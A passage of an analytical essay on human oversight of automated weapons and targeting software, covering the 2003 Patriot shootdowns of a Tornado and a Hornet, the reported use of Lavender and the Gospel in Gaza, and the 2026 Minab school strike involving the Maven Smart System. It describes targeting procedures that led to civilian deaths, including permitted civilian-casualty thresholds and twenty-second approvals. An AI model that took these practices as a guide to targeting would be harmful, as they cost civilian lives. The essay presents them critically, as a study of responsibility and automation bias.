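5. The battery fires. In *semi-automatic* mode it does so only if an operator authorises the shot. In *automatic* mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Either way, the crew can still abort the interceptor in flight.

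The Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, points out that it operates lower down, in crowded air where objects are much easier to misidentify. The mode was also close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence what the software did next.

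The Army originally instructed crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War they switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, because people couldn't respond to a ballistic missile attack step by step fast enough. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with the Patriot after the war that it began to rely on automatic mode, while training its crews less and staffing them with less experienced soldiers. He warned against this in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody.

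### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The Army had based the criteria for this classification on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

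An answer from the Tornado's transponder would have corrected the mistake. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the flight and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Mode 1 might still have identified the aircraft if the fault hadn't disabled it too, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes.

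The codes may have been missing partly because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had no wider picture of which aircraft were flying where.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol was right. They fired within their rules of engagement. The board judged that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had taught them to recognise threats in general, with less attention to false alarms.

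### The Hornet

After the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode couldn't fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. (American pilots had also become wary of the Patriots. Two days after the Tornado was lost, an F-16 pilot who thought a battery's radar had targeted him fired a missile at it and damaged the radar.)

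Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 Hornet back to his aircraft carrier. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion's command centre marked it as one. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also identified a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command's investigators found that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident".

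This confidence would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent. If two radars each give a false alarm once in 100 cases, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in only one case in 10,000. But if the same interference or software flaw causes both false alarms, the second report adds almost no evidence.

In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. White saw two flashes and tried to turn away, but the missiles reached him in less than ten seconds.

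The *Post* reported that the command centre had ordered the launch, but Central Command's summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, fits Hawley's version better. The centre violated the proper procedures by ordering the battery "to launch status". If Hawley is right, no human decided to fire at that moment. The standby rule was supposed to guarantee a human decision, but it depended on the director remembering which mode the battery was in.

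It is less clear what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken White's jet for a missile, but didn't explain how. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference created a track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor flew towards it, searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the Hornet nearby. If so, a working transponder might not have saved White, because the software wasn't tracking his aircraft. Investigators had little evidence to settle the question. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, whereas the Kabul inquiry had hours of video and chat logs.

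A battery in Jordan had seen the false tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs was in his battalion's operations centre when soldiers were watching a Navy F-18 that appeared to be a missile, and an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!"

Riggs, relying on unnamed Army sources, describes two other incidents in which a little more time or doubt seems to have kept officers from firing. About 100 miles to the south, the other Hornet in White's pair also began to appear as a missile on a battery's screens. That crew had more time, and its officers checked the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch. The next day, the battery that had killed White tracked what appeared to be fifteen missiles at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and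 had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister who presented the Tornado findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame", and his statement of May 2004 named the transponder failure as one of several. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole war and found three main weaknesses.

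Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, the Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar planes didn't reliably share what they detected, which could leave a battery "very much alone". In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests had revealed such communication problems as far back as the early 1990s.

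The board also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which this war did not involve. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very reliable classifier makes many dangerous mistakes. If the software mislabeled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would be friendly aircraft. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts 11 engagements by American Patriots, of which two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

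A crew that knew these numbers would have had good reason to check each symbol, but the Army had told crews to trust the system.

### Why the crew couldn't supervise

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who then worked on the Army's study of the errors. He answered that the Army was asking crews to do something people do very badly.

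Watching a machine that is nearly always right is tiring, and attention drifts. The supervisor also loses track of the situation, because she hasn't made the earlier decisions that would have kept her informed. When something odd happens, she uses up the minute working out what is going on. (Laboratory experiments on automation bias have measured related effects.) Her skills fade too, because the machine does the routine work she would have practised on.

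Overruling software therefore takes more expertise than operating a simpler machine by hand. The operator has to know how the program classifies objects and where it tends to fail. But Patriot training consisted largely of rote drills, and routine transfers moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley concludes that such a system is fully automatic in practice when its crew is badly trained.

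Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that he was right, but the British board independently criticised the same training. His explanation fits the Hornet shootdown better than the Tornado one. A more expert director would probably have remembered what happens when a launcher becomes ready in automatic mode, which was the problem in the Hornet case, but even an expert in the Tornado battery would have lacked the codes and the shared air picture.

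The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley's findings suggest that this would help only if operators also had more practice and better information. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

### Discipline and repairs

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted in the Hornet case either. Yet Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors after launch. He doesn't say whether the director received it. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved because the board was judging in hindsight a choice the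 director had only seconds to make.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, immediately took away their authority to shoot, even in self-defence. In 2017 it still had to approve every shot. The Army added checks before a launch and used examples like those from Iraq to teach crews to question the system's classifications, but it barely lengthened the training. Hawley reports that crews testing later software upgrades still made the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when a test departed from its script.

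On the British side, the senior commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its transponder with a controller after take-off. He also asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Neither step depends on anyone staying alert for hours.

### Did the blame fall on the operators?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame for accidents like these despite having little control, and the technology keeps its reputation.

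Elish's cases are civilian. In 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had mostly been monitoring it. They misread the situation and 228 people died. The official report described several causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish doesn't think operators get blamed after every accident. When software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, the public learned of it only after months of inquiries, and by then investigators had assigned the fault to the manufacturer.

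The first half of her thesis fits the Patriot very well. The crews hadn't written the criteria, chosen the training or sent a battery to war without its communications equipment. In the Hornet case, the decisive human error was an order whose effect the director didn't intend.

The second half of Elish's description mostly doesn't fit. No operator faced charges, and The Independent's headline, *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado*, focused on the equipment. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he didn't hold the soldiers responsible, though he worried that the Army might scapegoat them. The recommended reprimand comes closest to what Elish describes, because it was aimed at the person nearest to the launch rather than at those who had made automatic mode routine.

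Some of the early blame fell on the victims, the Tornado's crew, who had even less control over the Patriot than its operators did. Soldiers in the battery that later shot down White first heard that the crew was at fault, and press reports said the airmen had failed to turn on their transponder. The British board concluded that the navigator hadn't switched it off, either deliberately or by accident.

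The Patriot also kept its reputation without anyone taking the blame. Riggs notes that the Army's official record of the system's performance in the war left out the hundreds of false tracks. So an institution can protect a technology without blaming anyone, which Elish's metaphor of the "moral crumple zone" doesn't quite capture.

Her advice to look beyond the operator is still sound. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the two Patriot errors, among other cases, to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. The people who made those earlier decisions had time. The Army had 11 years to act on Hawley's paper, weeks or months to warn its crews about the false tracks, and ten days after the Tornado was shot down to find a safer check than the standby rule. No one deserves much blame for what they did in the last minute in either case. It is more reasonable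 to hold the officers in charge of training, criteria and warnings responsible, at least by virtue of their office, but the inquiries' recommendations dealt with equipment and procedures.

### The price of waiting

A slower human decision can also kill people. The Patriots had real missiles to stop, and coalition officers feared that some would carry chemical weapons. On 20 March a battery shot down a missile over Kuwait, and Army commanders credited the system with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at a nearby camp. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements against ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles hurt anyone in the coalition.

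An Iraqi missile could fly at up to three times the speed of sound, or about a kilometre per second. If an officer takes ten seconds to check again, the missile is ten kilometres closer, and the crew may lose its only chance to hit it. Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is necessary against many missiles at once, because operators who insist on approving each shot will fall behind. Iraq had already fired its last ballistic missile when the Air Force took over the decision to fire, but Hawley writes that the change effectively took the Patriots out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission.

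Firing can be right even when the symbol may well be false. In the earlier example, there were four false missiles for every nine real ones. Suppose that a real missile would kill ten people on average and that each false one is an aircraft with a crew of two. Holding fire would then lead to about seven deaths per symbol on average, and firing to less than one, so a crew that can learn nothing more in the time it has should fire.

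But this result depends heavily on how often the symbol is wrong. If there really were hundreds of false tracks for nine missiles, as Riggs reports, the case for holding fire is much stronger. The calculation also assumes that the crew can't learn anything more. If they can see the track's speed with one keystroke, it is usually worth checking, and designers could put it on the main screen. Better transponders and narrower criteria would make the decision safer without slowing it down. The argument for speed is therefore a good defence of the soldiers but a much weaker one of their equipment and training.

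### The same problem at sea and in the Gulf

*Meaning-less Human Control* compares the Patriot errors with the shooting down of three airliners by air-defence crews: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. Crews have also continued to misidentify friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, deployed in the Red Sea, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and nearly hit a second. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the Navy's summary blamed a lack of joint training and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough. People called for a cease-fire, but others ignored or didn't hear them.

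Another friendly-fire incident occurred in Kuwait in 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a commentary in Defense Daily, argues that the Kuwaiti operators followed their procedures correctly, but that those procedures assumed a shared air picture that didn't exist. The commentary is one writer's opinion, but it closely resembles what the Defense Science Board found 21 years earlier.

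Small attack drones make the task harder still. They fly much more slowly than missiles, but defenders often notice them late. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour, first seen two kilometres away, arrives in 40 seconds, which is less time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had. Many small drones are also too cheap to carry a secure transponder, so defenders can't rely on a coded reply to identify whose drone it is when both sides fly them over the same ground.

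## Target lists in Gaza: approvals reported at about twenty seconds each

One of the Israeli officers who approved bombing targets in Gaza in late 2023 says he spent about twenty seconds on each, working through a list of names that software had produced. That is less time than the Patriot crew had before it fired at the Tornado, even though the officers had no missile flying towards them.

The targeting systems used in Gaza, like the American Maven Smart System, are decision-support systems, so a human rather than a robot decides whether to fire. A book on military AI, published in English under a pen name in 2021, described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Reporters later identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The "target machine" he proposed speeds up the search but makes the approval bottleneck worse, because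 more names reach the people who have to approve them.

### A score for almost everyone in Gaza

The Israeli army uses a system called the *Gospel* (*Habsora* in Hebrew) to find buildings and other structures to target, and one called *Lavender* to find people. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the Gospel's lists include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", large civilian buildings that the army attacks to shock the population. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites anonymous members of the army's targeting division who said that automation had raised output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day", a 730-fold increase. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (OPB, 2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023.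 That is over 300 a day, but the number that came from the Gospel isn't public.

Lavender probably relies on a method called positive-unlabeled learning. Developers give the software data on people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and on a much larger number whose status is unconfirmed. The software finds characteristics common in the first group and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble that group. The 2021 book suggests characteristics such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These may be useful clues in peacetime, but bombing forces many civilians to move house and change phones too.

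According to the officers who described it, the system gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. Officers then set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names, or 1.6 percent of the population.

### What six officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is the main account of how officers used these scores. +972 Magazine, an online publication run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published the investigation in April 2024 with its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

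In earlier wars, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers built a detailed file on each one first. After Hamas-led attackers killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, whatever his rank. It had never tracked the junior members, so it had no files on them. The officers described a much shorter procedure for these men:

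1. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand. They found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.
2. For each junior target, an officer confirmed that the person was a man, for example by listening to his voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because the military wings have no female members. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., took about twenty seconds for this and did dozens a day.
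3. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the targeting officer when a marked man entered his family's home.
4. Another program estimated how many civilians were in the house. The permitted number of civilian deaths for each junior militant was 15 or 20, depending on the source. B. said that it changed over time and had at one point fallen to five. For a few senior commanders, it was more than 100.
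5. The air force bombed the house, usually with unguided bombs if the target was junior, because guided ones were expensive and scarce. Afterwards, nobody checked who had died.

The program's estimate of civilians in a house was crude. Abraham explains that it took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If ten people had lived in a house and half the neighbourhood had gone, the program counted five. But a family usually leaves or stays together, so the house is more likely to hold ten people or nobody, and it may also shelter relatives from elsewhere. With a limit of five, an officer could approve a strike on a house with ten civilians inside. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

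### What the army disputes and what it concedes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) denies that it kept such a kill list. In a statement updated in October 2026, it calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references intelligence, and says a person's presence in it can never be the only reason to attack him. According to the statement, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the civilian harm expected from that particular attack.

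Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts partly agree, since in both, software does the initial screening and a human approves the result. They differ over what happens between those two steps. B. directly contradicted the army's statement by presenting the quick check as the protocol itself. Without that claim, both accounts could be honest if units departed from the rules, since the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing their work.

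In December 2024 The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* supported parts of the testimony. It found that the army had used up much of its database of vetted targets within days and then adopted an unproven AI system on a vast scale. It also reported that some units treated anyone listed on Lavender as a confirmed militant. According to the IDF (2025), this claim came from three officers among more than a hundred people interviewed. The army said it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It also denied giving sweeping authority to endanger 20 civilians per strike. It conceded that officers had lacked the time or resources for some checks on civilian harm in certain phases of the war, but argued that this was lawful.

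Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?" and found a 2023 presentation by a Unit 8200 officer about software for "finding new terrorists". It couldn't document when or where the army had used these tools. Some senior officers doubted whether the software's recommendations got enough scrutiny, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by The Jerusalem Post.

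There is good evidence that the army had software for scoring people, and the army has partly admitted the weak checks on civilian harm. The error rate and the twenty seconds are less certain because they depend on anonymous testimony, and the three officers in the *Times* may include some of Abraham's six. B. gave the twenty-second figure to describe his own routine, but later reports have presented it as an average for the whole army.

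### Two hundred hours or six thousand

At twenty seconds per name, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, it would take about 6,170 hours. Fifty officers reviewing names for eight hours a day would finish in half a day at the faster rate and in a little over two weeks at the slower one. Compiling a full file on each person, at four hours per file, would take them more than a year. The army couldn't have investigated every junior member of Hamas in the old way within a few weeks, but it could have spent ten minutes on each name in that time.

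This calculation doesn't show that anyone approved 37,000 strikes in 206 hours, because nobody has published how many of the marked people the army attacked or how many names officers rejected. There may also have been other checks. B. said that permission to bomb was "subject to an examination of collateral damage", and a commander or lawyer may have spent much longer on that. But that examination is an estimate of how many bystanders will die, made on the assumption that the man is a militant. According to Abraham's sources, no check after the twenty seconds would have caught a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

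A strike could also come hours after a quick approval. One officer recalled a target who was at home at eight in the evening, but the air force didn't bomb the house until three in the morning. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. The seven hours in between left plenty of time to check again.

In these accounts, the time pressure came mostly from demands for more targets. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets, and that on days without enough high scores "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. According to +972, the pressure began at the top. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* relays the magazine's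 claim that when the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets hit in the first 48 hours, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. TRT Haber is a Turkish state broadcaster and its wording is openly partisan, so this exchange needs better confirmation.

The army replies that thousands of attackers had broken into Israel and rockets were still falling on its cities, so it had to hit thousands of targets quickly. That may justify hurried strikes on rocket launchers in the first days, but it hardly justifies striking a junior militant asleep at home several weeks later, partly because his house was easy to find. Abraham's sources also said that the army later stopped mass-producing such targets, partly because of American pressure, which it couldn't have done so easily if survival had depended on the pace.

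### What someone can learn in twenty seconds

B.'s check probably helped a little, although he said he had "zero added value as a human". Suppose 10 of 100 names are wrong, and in five of those cases a woman is now using the phone. An officer who listens for a male voice removes those five and leaves five wrong names among 95. The check fails when the phone has passed to another man. According to B., most of Lavender's errors happened this way, because militants gave their phones to a son or an older brother.

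The real error rate may also have been higher than 10 percent. The sample came from a single point in time, and each time officers lowered the threshold, they added people with weaker evidence against them. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have judged Lavender correct when it marked a civil defence worker.

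To judge whether a particular man was a lawful target, an officer would need to know at least why the man had a high score, whether he still had the same phone and what, if anything, he did for Hamas. Even a short summary of this is hard to read in twenty seconds. B. was applying a general policy about men with high scores and learned almost nothing about each man he approved as a target.

### Who answers for a name on the list

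An officer in B.'s position still bears some of the blame. If he knew about the 10 percent error rate and approved fifty names a day, he should have expected about five to be wrong, minus the few his check removed. The army didn't require him to open the intelligence file, but nothing in the testimony suggests that it forbade him to. He had reasons not to, though. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, while one who goes along with it can blame the software. This pressure encourages automation bias and reduces his share of the blame.

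The people who set the threshold had far more influence than any approver. Suppose 10,000 people score above a strict threshold and 95 percent of them are militants, so the list has 500 wrong names. If an officer lowers the threshold and the list gains another 10,000 people, of whom only 70 percent are militants, he has added 3,000 wrong names. No individual approver could do that much damage, or prevent it with a twenty-second check. The officers who set the permitted number of civilian deaths had similar power, and both groups could take hours or days to decide.

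Generals don't bear all of this responsibility. The officer who added 1,200 names later called it a serious decision and said that "such decisions were not made at high levels". His superiors are responsible for leaving that decision to him.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that an army that accepts a known error rate of 10 percent is virtually certain to attack people it may not attack. They conclude that the state is therefore responsible, and possibly individuals too, if the attacks amount to war crimes. As it stands, this argument would also condemn a commander who relies on careful human analysts for thousands of targets, because some of those targets are certain to be wrong too, and the law doesn't require perfection. The better legal objection is that the army could have checked more carefully and, if the testimony is true, chose not to. The duty to take precautions requires every feasible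 check, and ten minutes per name was feasible. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who have analysed Lavender, also conclude that the system violates the law of war. The title of their interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), attributes the harm to the system's design.

Approval can also protect everyone involved from blame. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Every strike has a name, a score and an officer's signature. The officer can say that the army had approved the software, and the army can say that an officer approved the target. So far hardly anybody has taken the blame, not even the operators, who would take it in Elish's "moral crumple zone". The army said in January 2025 that it was examining many hundreds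 of incidents and allegations. TRT Haber, citing a count by +972, reports that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases and no senior officer had gone on trial.

The army says it can't investigate anonymous claims. This is true of the individual stories, but the army could check its own records. Targeting software normally logs when a user opens a file and when they approve it, so the army could probably find out how long officers spent on each name. It has much less evidence about who died, because officers stopped checking the results of strikes on junior targets.

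### Whether a system makes killing easier

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that people who worry about angry soldiers overlook a colder kind of atrocity. They wrote about autonomous weapons, before Abraham published his investigation, but much of their argument applies to target lists too. When an army sorts people into categories by their data, it ignores individual differences that might show that someone shouldn't be a target. The work also changes the people who do it. Renic and Schwarz borrow three processes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres:

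- *Authorization* means that people give up their own judgement because an authority has approved the killing. Renic and Schwarz think that software can acquire this authority because it seems neutral and superior. Abraham's sources said the army asked them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order.
- *Routinization* breaks the work into small repeated tasks, so that moral questions rarely come up. Listening for a male voice dozens of times a day is a good example.
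- *Dehumanization* removes the victims from moral concern. One officer called the junior militants "garbage targets".

Their historical comparison is the American "body count" in Vietnam, where commanders measured success by the number of enemies killed and soldiers had an incentive to count almost any dead Vietnamese as an enemy. An Israeli source similarly complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

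Several of Abraham's sources described a desire for revenge after 7 October, and one spoke of hysteria among professional officers. It seems that anger helped loosen the limits, and the system then let people apply the looser limits calmly. B. defended the software because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, which is close to Arkin's case for robots. But he added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Renic and Schwarz would agree that the coldness made it easier.

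The army defends these tools by saying they show an analyst more evidence. An analyst searching by hand may miss that a phone changed owners last week or that a report about a house is two years old, whereas software can gather such facts in seconds. In a statement to The Washington Post, reprinted by the NZ Herald, the army said that if anything its tools had "minimised collateral damage". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory make targeting decisions much more accurate.

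The benefit depends on someone reading the extra evidence. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* says humans probably still create the actual targets, and it expects commanders to want several people to cross-check each one, which would use up some of the time the software saves. If the army worked this way, its defence is good, but the officers say it used the time saved on more targets.

A more accurate system can still kill more people by mistake if it makes the list much longer. Suppose officers who build every file by hand get 2 percent of their targets wrong, or two people on a list of 100 senior commanders. Software with half that error rate would put 370 wrong names on a list of 37,000.

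## The Minab school strike of February 2026: a fast target list and the law on mistakes

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A Tomahawk is a cruise missile that flies to coordinates people have given it, rather than a robot that looks for a target. The strike is therefore relevant to only one part of the worry about armed robots, which is how the pace of combat affects human judgement.

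The missile flies at only about the speed of an airliner and needs more than half an hour to cover 500 kilometres. The hurry came earlier, when US Central Command staff were preparing the target list. They were listing places, whereas the Israeli officers in Gaza had worked through tens of thousands of names, but both groups used software that sped up the listing and worked at a pace their superiors had set.

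### The morning of the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood at the edge of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to a resident interviewed for Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, staff began calling parents to collect their children at around 10 a.m., about 15 minutes before the authorities closed all schools in the country. The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45.

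The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its findings in September. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had gone after the first strike.

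In *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), Joseph Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer, draws on press reports to describe a strike by three missiles. He says the second hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils. He asks whether anyone looked at the effect of the first missile before the next ones arrived. There was hardly any chance to do so if the crew launched them all together, but the public doesn't know whether it did.

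The missiles almost certainly hit what the Americans had aimed at. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) cites direct hits on the school and on separate buildings across the base as evidence of accurate guided weapons. The UN mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

There is no final count of the dead, and the published figures come from different places:

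- At least 156, mostly children, according to the UN mission.
- 156, according to Minab's prosecutor. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, lists his groups of victims (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician), which add up to 155.
- 157, including 123 children, according to independent investigators whom Shalev cites. Fifteen of the children were six years old.
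- 168, according to Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Amnesty International gives the same total and says that more than 100 were children.
- At least 165 pupils, teachers and parents, according to Orenstein, writing in March.
- At least 175, according to what Iranian authorities told *The New York Times* in March, a figure repeated in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

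The figures near 156 seem the most reliable, since the prosecutor's figure includes a breakdown and the UN mission had half a year to check. In the first weeks, Iran's internet shutdown kept Human Rights Watch from safely speaking to witnesses or families.

### What the Maven Smart System did

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system made by the American software company Palantir Technologies. It grew out of Project Maven but now covers much more of the kill chain. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* describes it as combining more than 150 data inputs into a single picture that commanders can use to plan and direct operations.

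Most of what follows about the inside of Central Command comes from that article, whose authors spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials asked not to be named. A building like the one in Minab passed through roughly these steps:

1. An intelligence agency recorded the site in a database, with a label for what it was. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which collects intelligence for the Pentagon, had labelled the school building as part of the naval base.
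2. Central Command's staff fed the site into Maven with other possible targets. They used the system to assess how well each target served the aims of the operation and to prepare a proposed list. The Minab site came out as a recommended target for the first day.
3. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review such a list before anyone launches a weapon.

Staff in past conflicts needed hours for the second step. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. They were describing the preparation of the list. To check whether a building still matches its label, somebody has to look at a recent picture of it or ask someone who has. Maven didn't make that check any slower, and in principle the staff could have spent the hours they saved on it.

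The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and the officials said that the order compressed the time for finalising targets and created a sense of urgency. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers had approved many of these targets beforehand, so this interval isn't the time anyone had to consider each one.

Washington created this pressure by choosing the date and the number of targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and spreading the same strikes over two weeks would give the enemy time to hide its missiles and fire some of them. That is a good reason to hit launchers and command posts at once, but a poor reason to hit every building on a naval base in the first hours, since buildings can't be moved. Amnesty International notes that the school would have been empty if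 the strike had come at night.

### A label that nobody corrected

The label in the database had probably been right at first, because the school building had once belonged to the base. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Human Rights Watch's satellite images show a wall went up between February and September 2016, separating the school from the rest of the compound. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the separation was complete no later than 2017. Orenstein adds that workers had removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. By 2018, a satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

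This information was public. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, cites a Reuters investigation that found that the school, whose website had photos of girls in uniform, had been active online for years.

At least one American, an intelligence analyst, noticed the changes in 2019 and logged remarks about them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the *Los Angeles Times*. But the analyst used a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies the targeting staff. The remarks stayed in that system for about seven years, and the label in the database was not changed.

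Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target, the officials said. It isn't clear why they expected this. The expectation made the absence of a warning look like a sign that the information was current and consistent, but a missing warning is only reassuring if the system would have given one.

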